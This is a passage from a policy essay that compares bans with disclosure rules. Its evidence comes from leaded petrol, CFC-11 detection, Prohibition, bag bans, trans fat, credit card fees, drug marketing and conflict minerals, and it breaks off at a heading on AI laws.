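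According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), workplaces improved after OSHA's releases only in areas where unions were strong. Managers may have concluded from reading about a neighbour's fine that OSHA was more active than they had thought, but that alone should have led to improvements everywhere. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and that employers improve safety in advance to avoid the dispute. In the deterrence condition, the harm that dispute would do to the employer is part of the penalty.

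Press releases cost OSHA very little, but like the mine safety filings they depend on inspectors who enforce a prohibition.

### Leaded petrol

From the 1920s, refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and car exhausts spread the lead through the air. Lead damages children's brains and raises adults' blood pressure. The United States removed lead from petrol in stages. Most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so they needed unleaded petrol. The EPA cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. A full ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

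In national health surveys, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between early 1976 and early 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the fall in the amount of lead that refiners used in petrol. By 1988–91 the average was 2.8. The reduction in petrol lead was only part of the cause, because food companies were also giving up lead solder in cans and the government had banned lead in house paint in 1978. But the blood tests measured people's exposure directly, which few studies of disclosure rules have been able to do.

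The phase-out's effect on health is harder to show, because much else about American life changed over those twenty years. Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik found a cleaner test in motor racing, which was exempt from the ban. NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, switched to unleaded fuel in 2007. Comparing places near racetracks with places farther away, before and after the switch, they found that leaded racing fuel had raised lead levels in the air, the share of children with high blood lead and the death rate among elderly people. They put the damage from these deaths at more than $1,100 per gram of lead. That estimate comes from particular places and a much later period, so it would be wrong to multiply it by all the lead in 1970s petrol, but the study is good evidence that removing lead saved lives.

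The phase-out was also easy to enforce against refiners, because the country had only a few hundred refineries and a laboratory can measure the lead in a sample of fuel. Drivers were a bigger problem. Leaded petrol was cheaper, so some people put it in cars that needed unleaded, even though the EPA had required narrower filler pipes that a leaded pump nozzle wouldn't fit. Once refiners had to remove nearly all the lead, drivers' choice of petrol mattered much less.

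Refiners had other ways to prevent engine knock, such as changing how they processed the oil. For several years, the EPA also let refiners that cut lead faster than required sell their unused allowances to others. This reduced the gain from cheating, because a refiner that found the change expensive could legally buy allowances and make the change later.

Other countries followed over several decades, and in 2021 Algeria became the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Having few producers did not always make the phase-out easier. Innospec, by then one of the last makers of the lead additive, admitted in 2010 to paying bribes in Indonesia and Iraq to keep selling it.

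### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty adopted in 1987, committed governments to phase out these chemicals, and every country eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. A limited number of companies made CFCs, and some of the largest expected to sell the replacements. Apart from exempt uses, legal production had ended worldwide by 2010.

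Emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, fell from about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000 in 2002–2012. Emissions continued after production stopped because old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole. The organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

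The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for short-term changes to measure the treaty's success. At its worst in 2025, the ozone deficit was 36.7 million tonnes, more than 25% smaller than the 1990–2010 average, and WMO (2026) ranks that year's hole among the weakest since 1992. This year's ozone loss was greater, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes that to the weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track.

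### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

Scientists discovered the most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol by monitoring the air. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that from 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only half as fast as before, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

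A rough calculation shows how a concentration can reveal emissions. In 2016 the atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas lasts about 57.5 years on average, so

5,400,000 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 94,000 tonnes

broke down that year. If nobody had released any more, the total would have fallen by that amount. It actually fell by only about 24,000 tonnes, so new emissions must have been around 70,000. Montzka and colleagues' fuller model gives 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, which is 13,000 more than in the previous decade.

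Montzka and colleagues found that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for as much as half of the apparent rise in CFC-11 emissions. But those changes could not explain why the difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air samples that were high in CFC-11 had also begun to be high in other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely source, because foam and equipment would have had to start leaking about twice as fast as they had fifteen years earlier. The remaining explanation was that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

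Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma helped locate the source. They recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Researchers combined these readings with models of how the wind had carried the gas. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, as Nature Asia reported. That was 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody could trace the rest with confidence. The researchers wrote in The Conversation (2019) that the network of stations that detect regional emissions had gaps.

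The stations could trace the emissions to a region but not to a firm. The campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the rise. A UN-backed assessment later confirmed that the rogue emissions had fallen significantly since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, but the air measurements alone can't show how much each contributed.

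The governments' own reports would never have revealed the breach, because they omitted the illegal production. Even with air monitoring, the world learned of the breach about five years after it began. A future breach could take longer to detect. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

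The treaty also has a legal gap because it exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. Inspectors therefore can't punish these leaks as breaches of the ban. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the leaks are holding back the ozone layer's recovery. *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (Scientific Frontline, 2026) gives the projected delay as about seven years.

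### Alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Legal sales largely stopped, so sales records no longer showed how much people drank. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that it fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. Consumption was almost the same immediately after repeal as in Prohibition's last years, which suggests that by then the law was no longer reducing drinking much. The Depression may have kept consumption below its earlier level instead.

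These are only before-and-after comparisons. An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that drinking had been declining since 1910 and was lowest during the economic slump of 1921. It cites an older estimate by Clark Warburton that people bought about 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14.

Attempts to isolate the law's effect have produced smaller estimates. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition might even have increased drinking. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills, 2004) used death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers, and estimated that national Prohibition reduced them by 10% to 20%. Earlier state bans had made little difference. Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop, so deaths from it are an imperfect measure of how much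 people were drinking at the time. Still, a 10% to 20% fall in these deaths would be a real health benefit, and it is evidence against the claim that the law achieved nothing.

The deterrence condition helps explain why so much drinking returned. Almost anyone could make alcohol from sugar or fruit, and the federal government began with only about 1,500 agents to stop them. Customers of illegal bars wanted them to stay open, so they had less reason to report violations than a family living beside a polluting factory. The gain from selling was large because many people were willing to pay. Miron suggests that prices may not have risen much, since illegal sellers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations.

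Illegal sellers also had an incentive to deal in stronger drinks. A lorry of whisky at 40% alcohol carries eight times as much alcohol as the same volume of beer at 5%, and it is no easier to spot. Without reliable labels, buyers could not be sure what was in the bottle. Some died from drinking industrial alcohol, which federal rules required manufacturers to poison so that people wouldn't drink it. A ban can therefore remove information that the legal market provided.

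### Plastic bags and bin bags

Bans on plastic shopping bags are much easier to enforce, because anyone at the checkout can see a breach. By the end of 2023, about one in three Americans lived under a law that banned the bags or required a fee for them. *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines* (Papp and Oremus, 2025) uses differences in where and when 182 of these laws began. Its data come from 45,067 clean-ups between 2016 and 2023 in which volunteers counted what they picked up from coasts, rivers and lakes.

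Bags made up 4.5% of the litter items on average. The laws reduced that share by 25% to 47%, depending on the method, compared with places that had no such law. At the average, bags would make up 2.4% to 3.4% of the litter instead of 4.5%. The share rose over the period in places with and without a law, but much less in those with one. The effect grew over time and showed no sign of fading within five years.

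The placebo tests support this result. Bag laws should not affect plastic bottles, straws or food containers, and Papp and Oremus found no fall in those. They also left out neighbouring areas, where shoppers might have gone to avoid a ban. Most of the benefit came from places where bags had been a large part of the litter, and places that started with few bags saw no effect. Volunteers also found fewer entangled animals in areas with bag laws, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

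Partial bans, which exempt thicker plastic bags, had the smallest and least certain effect. Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2022) found the reason in Chicago, where shops responded to a ban on thin bags by giving away thicker ones. The city then replaced the ban with a small tax on all disposable bags, paper included, and people used far fewer of them. Papp and Oremus also found that fees seemed to reduce litter more than bans did, though they had fewer fees to study.

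Shoppers had also been using free bags to line their bins. Taylor (2019), in *Bag leakage*, measured what happened in California when bans removed the bags. According to a 2017 draft, the study compared sales at shops where a ban had started with sales at shops where one had yet to start. Chicago Booth says the study covered 546 retailers.

| | Change after the bans |
|---|---|
| Plastic in carryout bags | −40 million pounds a year |
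| Plastic in bin bags | +12 million pounds a year |
| Sales of small bin bags | +120% |
| Sales of medium bin bags | +64% |
| Sales of tall kitchen bin bags | +6% |

The extra bin bags therefore offset 30% of the plastic saved. A separate California study, described in the University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales*, also found that sales of small bin bags rose sharply while sales of the kitchen size changed little. Taylor estimated that people had been reusing 12% to 22% of their carryout bags as bin bags, which was more reuse than legislators had assumed.

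Whether this counts as failure depends on which harm the ban was meant to reduce. A bin bag full of rubbish usually goes to a landfill, while an empty shopping bag can blow into a river. If the aim is less litter on beaches, Taylor's finding only slightly weakens the success that Papp and Oremus measured. If the aim is to use less plastic, counting only the missing shopping bags would overstate the benefit by more than 40%, giving a saving of 40 million pounds instead of the net 28 million.

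### Replacing one harmful chemical with another

Bin bags are a fairly harmless substitute. Replacing a banned chemical, such as bisphenol A (BPA), can be more dangerous. Manufacturers used BPA to make hard, clear plastic for bottles and to line food cans. It can imitate the hormone oestrogen, and the European Union banned it from babies' bottles in 2011. By then, many companies had begun to advertise "BPA-free" products, and some of them replaced BPA with two similar chemicals, bisphenol S and bisphenol F.

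In a 2015 review of 32 studies, Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden found that two replacements for BPA, bisphenol F and bisphenol S, acted on hormones in much the same way as BPA. In laboratory tests, bisphenol F was on average about as potent an oestrogen as BPA, and bisphenol S was about a third as potent. Most of the studies used cells in a dish, so they don't show how much harm either chemical does to people. But they give no reason to assume that a "BPA-free" bottle is safer.

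The problem arises because manufacturers want a replacement that does the same job in the same machines, and the best candidate is often a chemical with a very similar structure. That similarity also makes it more likely to have similar effects on the body. Regulators usually know less about the replacement, too, because researchers have spent years studying the banned chemical instead.

One remedy is to prohibit a whole family of chemicals. In December 2024, the EU adopted rules that ban BPA from most food packaging and also cover other bisphenols it has classified as hazardous. A broader ban is harder to get around, but it may also prohibit some useful and harmless chemicals, and it gives companies less time to develop something better.

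A flawed substitute can still be a large improvement. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and an intermediate generation of chemicals, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs, which should avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The treaty already had a scientific panel and regular meetings at which governments could add new substances, so they could address the problem without negotiating a new treaty.

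### Why some bans worked better

The bans on leaded petrol and CFCs applied to few producers, covered products that a laboratory could identify, and came when substitutes existed. Alcohol Prohibition had almost none of these advantages.

| Prohibition | Who had to obey | How officials could detect a breach | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol in the US | A few hundred refineries | Testing the fuel | Unleaded petrol |
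| CFCs | A limited number of chemical makers | Sampling the air, then finding the plant | Other coolants and foaming agents |
| Alcohol in the US | Anyone with sugar and a still | Searches and informers | Nothing most drinkers liked as much |
| Thin plastic bags | Every shop | Looking at the checkout | Paper, reusable or thicker plastic bags |

Each advantage changes part of the deterrence condition. A regulator with few producers to watch can check each one more often, and a reliable test makes each check more likely to succeed. A cheap substitute reduces the gain from cheating, so even a modest penalty can be enough to deter it. The bag laws covered many shops, but breaches were so visible that the number of shops mattered less. For CFC-11, a small number of illegal plants still escaped notice for years, apparently because foam makers still wanted the old chemical after the ban.

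Four well-known cases can't show how much each advantage contributes, especially since the same advantages make a ban easier to pass. The American chemical company DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits once it expected to be able to sell replacements. Harmful products with no good substitute often stay legal because their makers and users resist a ban. Existing bans are therefore probably easier to enforce than a ban on a randomly chosen harmful product would be, and a legislator who judges by their record will tend to expect too much from the next one.

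## The same problem under both kinds of rule

Legislators tend to ban what is easiest to ban, and they often pass disclosure rules where a ban would lack clear evidence of harm, a workable substitute or enough votes. Comparing the overall records of prohibitions and disclosure rules therefore cannot settle which kind works better.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be.

| | Fall in harm under a ban | Fall in harm under a disclosure rule |
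|---|---|---|
| Product with a cheap substitute | 80% | 60% |
| Product with no good substitute | 30% | 20% |

If legislators ban only products with cheap substitutes and require disclosure for the others, a researcher will observe an 80% fall under bans and a 20% fall under disclosure. Bans will seem better by 60 percentage points, though their real advantage is 20 points for one kind of product and 10 for the other. Bans can also look worse than they are if legislators use them only after disclosure has failed, because they will then apply to the hardest problems.

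The best evidence therefore comes from problems that governments have tried to address with both disclosure rules and prohibitions. Examples include trans fat, credit card charges, drug marketing and conflict minerals, though none is a clean experiment. The two kinds of rule often took effect at different times or applied to different conduct, and researchers did not always measure the same outcome for both.

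### Trans fat on the label

Food companies make artificial trans fat by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil. This "partially hydrogenated" oil is cheap and keeps well, but it raises harmful cholesterol and lowers protective cholesterol. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a campaign group, asked the FDA in 1994 to require trans fat to be listed on nutrition labels and a decade later to ban the oils, according to its *Peter's Memo*. The labelling rule took effect in 2006.

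Over roughly the same period, the average level of trans fat in American adults' blood fell by 54%, from 81.4 to 37.8 micromoles per litre. In *Plasma trans-fatty acid concentrations in fasting adults declined*, Vesper, Caudill and colleagues (2017) tested 1,613 adults from 1999–2000 and 2,462 from 2009–2010. As with lead, the blood tests measured people's exposure directly.

These figures don't show how much of the fall in trans fat levels was due to the label. The rule covered the whole country, so there was no comparison group, and some cities banned partially hydrogenated oils in restaurants from 2007. Companies had also begun switching oils before 2006 because of publicity about heart disease and the prospect of FDA action, according to Food Safety News' *Dramatic Drop in U.S. Trans Fat Levels* (2012). USDA Economic Research Service's *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults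 Fell* reports that a trans fat typical of partially hydrogenated oils fell by 58.6%, but one typical of dairy products also fell, by 51.3%. If reformulation explained everything, the dairy type should have fallen much less, although partially hydrogenated oils contain some of it too.

Labels gave manufacturers a reason to change their recipes. Otite, Jacobson and colleagues (2013), in *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods*, followed 270 products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, their average trans fat content had fallen by 49%, from 1.9 grams to 0.9. But the decline slowed from 30% in the first year to 12% over the next two years and 3% in the last.

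Companies apparently made the easy changes first. Trans fat fell by 88% in frozen chips and other potato products but by only 19% in popcorn, which had the most to begin with. Kellogg's cut the trans fat in its products from 2.3 grams per serving to 0.3, while General Mills went from 1.9 to 1.4. The study began a year after labelling did and missed companies that had reformulated early, so its figures probably understate the label's effect.

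The label also had a flaw, because the FDA let companies print "0 g" on any product with less than half a gram per serving. Someone who ate five servings with 0.4 grams each, all labeled "0 g", would consume 2 grams, the World Health Organization's daily target. A company that got below half a gram could expect no further reward from label readers, much as a Los Angeles restaurant gained nothing by scoring more than 90.

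Clapp, Curtis and colleagues checked the ingredient lists of 4,340 top-selling products for *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (2014). They found partially hydrogenated oils in 9% of the products, and 84% of those were labelled as having no trans fat. Most of the team worked for New York City's health department, which had already banned the oils in restaurants and favoured a national ban, but anyone could check the same ingredient lists.

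### What the bans on trans fat added

The federal label did not apply to restaurant food. New York City first asked restaurants to voluntarily stop using artificial trans fat, but *Cholesterol control beyond the clinic* (2009) reports that the share of restaurants using it did not fall. In December 2006 the city ordered restaurants to phase it out. By November 2008 the share had dropped from 50% to less than 2%.

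A survey of fast-food purchases found that the average trans fat per purchase also fell, from 2.9 grams in 2007 to 0.5 grams in 2009. Chains were changing their recipes nationally by then, so the city's ban may not account for the whole difference. In the major chains' French fries, trans fat and saturated fat together fell by more than half, so restaurants had not simply swapped one harmful fat for another.

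Six other New York counties had adopted similar bans by 2011. Including the five counties that make up New York City, researchers could compare 11 counties that had bans with others in the state that didn't. *Trans fat and cardiovascular disease mortality*, by Brandon Restrepo and Matthias Rieger (published in 2016), estimated that the bans reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke by 4.5%, or 13 per 100,000 people a year. Packaged food carried the federal label in both groups of counties, so this estimate is of the effect of adding a ban to a label.

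The counties with bans had lower death rates throughout, but *Do trans-fat bans save lives?* (Restrepo, 2014) shows that rates in counties with and without bans had been moving together before the bans. A more specific concern is that from 2010, New York City hospitals took steps to record causes of death more accurately, which could have lowered reported heart deaths without saving anyone. Restrepo and Rieger allowed for this in their model. They also found that deaths from all causes fell by about 15 per 100,000 among older people, which better records of causes can't explain.

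Hospital admissions fell as well. Three or more years after the bans, admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen by 6.2% more in the 11 counties than in 25 similarly urban counties without bans (confidence interval 3.2% to 9.2%). The difference was 7.8% for heart attacks alone and 3.6% for strokes alone, though the stroke estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

Together these results make it likely that the bans prevented heart disease, but they are weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be. Both depend on the same 11 counties, and New York City was adopting other health policies in those years, including calorie counts on menus.

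In 2003 Denmark became the first country to restrict artificial trans fat in all food, limiting it to 2% of the fat in a product. Restrepo and Rieger compared Denmark with a weighted mix of other wealthy countries and estimated that the law prevented about 14 deaths from heart disease and stroke per 100,000 people a year. This estimate is surprisingly large because Danes had already cut back on trans fat before the law. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* (Hyseni, Bromley and colleagues, 2017) reports that average consumption fell from 4.5 grams a day in 1976 to 1.5 in 1995. The law may have mattered most for people who still ate far more than the average, or something else may have reduced deaths at the same time.

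Hyseni and colleagues conclude that laws requiring companies to change their products work better than labels, with reductions of about 2.4 grams a day for the laws and 0.8 for labels. However, the 2.4 figure matches the fall in New York's fast-food survey, which measured grams per purchase, not per day. The ranking is plausible, but these figures don't show that laws are exactly three times as effective.

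The United States followed with a national ban. In an order published in the Federal Register (2015), the FDA gave companies until June 2018 to stop using partially hydrogenated oils. American law lets companies use an ingredient without approval if qualified experts generally agree that it is safe. The FDA found that experts no longer generally agreed that these oils were safe, so it did not have to prove that every use was harmful. A company could still apply to use them for a particular purpose if it had data showing a reasonable certainty of no harm, so the ban worked partly like a licensing rule.

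By then there was much less trans fat left to remove. According to Mondaq's *FDA Makes Final Determination on Partially Hydrogenated Oils*, the FDA estimated that Americans' consumption had fallen by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, and attributed much of the fall to labelling and the reformulation that followed. If that estimate is right, the national ban could remove at most the remaining 22%. But the 78% also includes any reduction from the local bans.

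### Credit card fees and repayments

The trans fat label came years before the national ban. The CARD Act, a 2009 US law on credit cards, introduced both kinds of rule within a few months. From February 2010, banks could not charge customers a fee for exceeding their credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August, the law limited most late fees to $25, or $35 for customers who had recently paid late.

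Many customers pay only the minimum each month, which can keep them in debt for years. Since February 2010, the disclosure rule has required monthly statements to show how long it would take to pay off the balance this way and what it would cost, next to the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest card-issuing banks. They compared consumer cards, which the law covered, with small-business cards, which it didn't cover but which banks market and approve in much the same way. They needed a comparison group because the law took effect just after the financial crisis, when borrowing was changing for many other reasons. Fees and interest on the two types of card had moved together before the law.

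The limits reduced fees by 1.6% of the amount borrowed per year. Across all American credit card debt, that would be $11.9 billion a year. Fees fell by 5.3 percentage points for customers with low credit scores, who had been paying by far the most. Banks mostly continued to let customers exceed their credit limits but stopped charging for it. Customers did not pay late more often when late fees fell.

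Bankers had warned that they would have to raise interest rates or lend less. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of either, although their margin of error means banks could have recovered up to 61% of the lost fees through higher interest. Their data end in 2011, so they don't cover any new charges banks may have introduced later.

Agarwal and colleagues explain why the banks did not recover the money. Suppose a card costs a typical borrower $100 a year in interest and $20 in fees. If borrowers compare the full $120, a bank that loses the fees can charge $120 in interest and its card will look no more expensive. If they compare only interest rates, the same increase will drive them away, so a bank with some profit to spare may accept the loss. The limits therefore saved borrowers money partly because so many borrowers had overlooked the fees. The same inattention would make a disclosure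 rule about fees less effective.

The repayment disclosure had a very small effect. The share of accounts paying roughly the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether these customers had previously been paying more or less. To estimate the most the disclosure could have saved, they assumed that all of them had been paying nothing. Each would then save $24 a year in interest. Averaged over accounts with a typical debt of $1,251, that is

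0.004 × $24 ÷ $1,251 ≈ 0.0077%

of the amount borrowed, or about $57 million a year nationally. The fee limits saved more than 200 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because the rules applied to different costs. The limits removed charges directly, whereas the disclosure could help only customers who had the money to repay faster. Many people who bank online also never open the full statement. A warning on the payment screen might have worked better, as might a running total of fees in dollars, like the one that reduced payday borrowing. Still, the study is the cleanest of the four cases, and it is strong evidence that this disclosure achieved very little.

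### Drug companies' visits and payments to doctors

Drug companies send sales representatives to persuade doctors to prescribe their products, a practice known as detailing. They also buy doctors meals and pay them to give talks or advice. Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted detailing. The restrictions were employers' rules, not laws, but they worked like prohibitions.

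*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) studied 19 such hospitals in five states. The team included George Loewenstein and Sunita Sah, whose experiments had shown how disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. The researchers compared 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 doctors elsewhere who had similar backgrounds and prescribing habits, according to ENTtoday.

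After the restrictions, the average promoted drug's share of prescriptions in its class fell by 1.67 percentage points from about 19%, and doctors prescribed more drugs that companies were not promoting. The change was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes. Psychiatric News' *Physician Prescribing Changed Following Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing* (2017) reports that it was also significant at eight of the 11 hospitals with the strictest policies, which limited gifts and visits and set penalties for breaking the rules. Only one of the other eight hospitals had a significant change.

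The difference in prescribing between hospitals with strict and weak policies suggests that the restrictions had an effect. But each hospital chose its own policy, and those with strict policies may also have discouraged expensive prescriptions in other ways. The study measured prescribing, not patients' health. Switching to a cheaper generic usually saves money without harming anyone, but an accompanying editorial warned that doctors who see fewer representatives may learn about useful new drugs later.

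Several states took the other approach and made companies report their payments to doctors. States without such a law usually have no record of payments, but Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, used payments that drug companies had to reveal under legal settlements covering every state. These payments totaled $316 million to 316,622 doctors from 2009 to 2011, or about $1,000 each.

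In states that published the payments, doctors who accepted less than $100 received less than similar doctors in states with no disclosure law, but doctors who accepted more than $100 received more. Payments for meals and talks fell, and payments for consulting rose. In states where companies reported only to the authorities, payments were no different from those in states with no law. Companies bore the cost of reporting in both cases, so Chen and colleagues conclude that publication worked mainly by making doctors reluctant to accept small payments.

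The reason large payments rose is less clear. A doctor may find a $5,000 consulting fee easier to defend in public than a series of free lunches, because the fee is for work. Companies may also have moved money from many doctors to a few who did not mind appearing in the register. If large payments influence prescribing more than small ones do, publication could have made the problem worse while reducing the number of doctors involved.

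Prohibitions may also account for part of the fall in small payments. Massachusetts, which began publishing payments online during the study, had restricted gifts and meals under the same 2008 law that required disclosure. Vermont had collected reports for several years before it banned most gifts in 2009. These restrictions would probably have reduced free meals in both states even without disclosure.

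The research doesn't show which approach reduces drug companies' influence more, because one study measured prescriptions and the other measured payments. A fair test would follow the same doctors' prescriptions under both approaches. Since 2014 a federal register has published payments nationwide, which gives researchers more data but leaves no states without disclosure for comparison.

### A reporting duty that emptied the mines

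In the other three cases, the conduct stayed lawful until somebody banned it, but with conflict minerals, a disclosure rule had many of the effects of a ban by itself. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo were raising money by taxing or controlling mines. In 2010 Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in electronics and many other products. Listed companies that need these minerals have to investigate whether the minerals came from Congo or its neighbours and report to the SEC. Companies may still buy them from anywhere, including a mine that a militia controls.

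Many buyers left the region anyway, before anyone had filed a report. The SEC did not finish its rule until August 2012, and the first reports were due in June 2014. But from April 2011, smelters were expected under an electronics industry scheme to prove that their minerals did not finance conflict, and most small Congolese mines could not provide that proof.

It often cost companies less to stop buying minerals from Congo than to check whether those minerals had financed a militia. Suppose a manufacturer can buy a batch of tin from Congo for $100,000 or from Indonesia for $103,000, and it would cost $20,000 to establish that the Congolese tin had not financed a militia. The manufacturer will buy from Indonesia whether the Congolese mine is violent or peaceful. The cost of proof hurt every mine that lacked paperwork. Even among companies that looked into their suppliers for the first reports,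 the GAO estimated that about two-thirds could not determine where their minerals came from.

Several studies found that violence increased. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim concluded that armed groups looted civilians more often after losing income from tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and that fighting shifted towards areas with gold, which is easier to smuggle. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt estimated in 2018 that battles rose by 44% and looting by 51% in areas with an average number of gold mines, compared with the years before the law.

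Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated in 2016 that the boycott raised the probability of infant death in villages near the affected mines by at least 143%. They used household surveys to compare children born before and after the boycott, both in those villages and elsewhere. They also found signs that mothers were using less health care, perhaps because families that depended on mining had lost their income.

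The timing makes all of these estimates uncertain. In September 2010, two months after Dodd-Frank became law, Congo's president suspended small-scale mining in three eastern provinces. The suspension lasted until March 2011, and the buyers' boycott began within weeks of its end. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to the American disclosure rule may therefore have come from the Congolese prohibition, though the president may have acted partly because of the American law. A new rebellion in 2012 also increased the fighting.

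Researchers who looked at later years disagree. Bok Baik and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies bought more responsibly once they had to file, and that conflict in mining areas declined. The GAO concluded that year that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo and was associated with the spread of violence around small gold mines. There is good evidence that the early boycott hurt mining communities, weaker evidence on how much, and no agreement on whether the reports have since done any good.

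### From disclosure to prohibition

| Problem | Result of disclosure | Result of prohibition | Why the two are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat | Average content of 270 labelled products fell by 49% in four years, as Otite and colleagues found | Deaths from heart disease and stroke fell by 4.5% in New York counties with bans | Labels came first, and local bans covered restaurants while labels covered packaged food |
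| Credit cards | At most $57 million a year saved through faster repayment | $11.9 billion a year saved in fees, as Agarwal and colleagues estimated | The disclosure concerned repayment and the limits concerned fees |
| Drug marketing | Small payments to doctors fell and large ones rose, as Chen and colleagues found | Promoted drugs' average share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 points | One study measured payments and the other prescriptions |
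| Conflict minerals | Buyers left the region, and the effect on violence is disputed | Congo suspended mining for six months, with no separate estimate of the effect | The suspension and the boycott happened almost together |

Disclosure contributed most in the case of trans fat, where it made the later ban cheaper. Companies had to find other oils to print a zero on the label, and by 2012 every category that Clapp and colleagues examined included products without partially hydrogenated oils. A company that has already paid to change its recipe has less reason to oppose a ban, because the ban will mainly cost competitors that haven't. The label also made trans fat easy to track, so researchers could show that progress had slowed to 3% a year. Without those figures, opponents of a ban could have argued more convincingly that the market was solving the problem.

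Credit card disclosures did not lead to a ban in the same way. American lenders had been disclosing interest rates and charges since 1968 under the Truth in Lending Act, which the CARD Act amended. Four decades of disclosure had not persuaded banks to give up fees that customers overlooked. Legislators could cite that record when they turned to limits, but the disclosures had not reduced what the limits would cost banks. In drug marketing, many hospitals restricted sales visits before the national register existed, so the register can't have led to those restrictions. Vermont's ban on gifts is a better example of disclosure leading to a ban, since the state already had several years of payment reports when it passed the ban.

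The conflict minerals law shows the danger of creating a ban by accident. A legislator who drafts a prohibition has to decide what it covers, when it starts and whether to exempt people who would lose their livelihoods. Nobody made those decisions for Congo's miners, because the law did not officially ban anything. Each buyer who left was avoiding a cost, and none had to consider what would happen if all the others left too.

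Disclosure can also delay a ban by letting legislators say they have dealt with the problem. Americans waited 12 years between the trans fat label and the deadline for the national ban, and the heart disease studies suggest that some died as a result. An earlier ban might have been impossible, since it would have faced more opposition from companies that had not yet changed their recipes. But Denmark restricted trans fat in 2003, before compulsory labels took effect in Canada in 2005 and the United States in 2006. Labels were one way to get companies to develop substitutes, but Danish companies had already reduced their use of trans fat over many years without them. Hyseni and colleagues credit a decade of sustained political will.

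## What AI laws require and forbid, and how developers have responded

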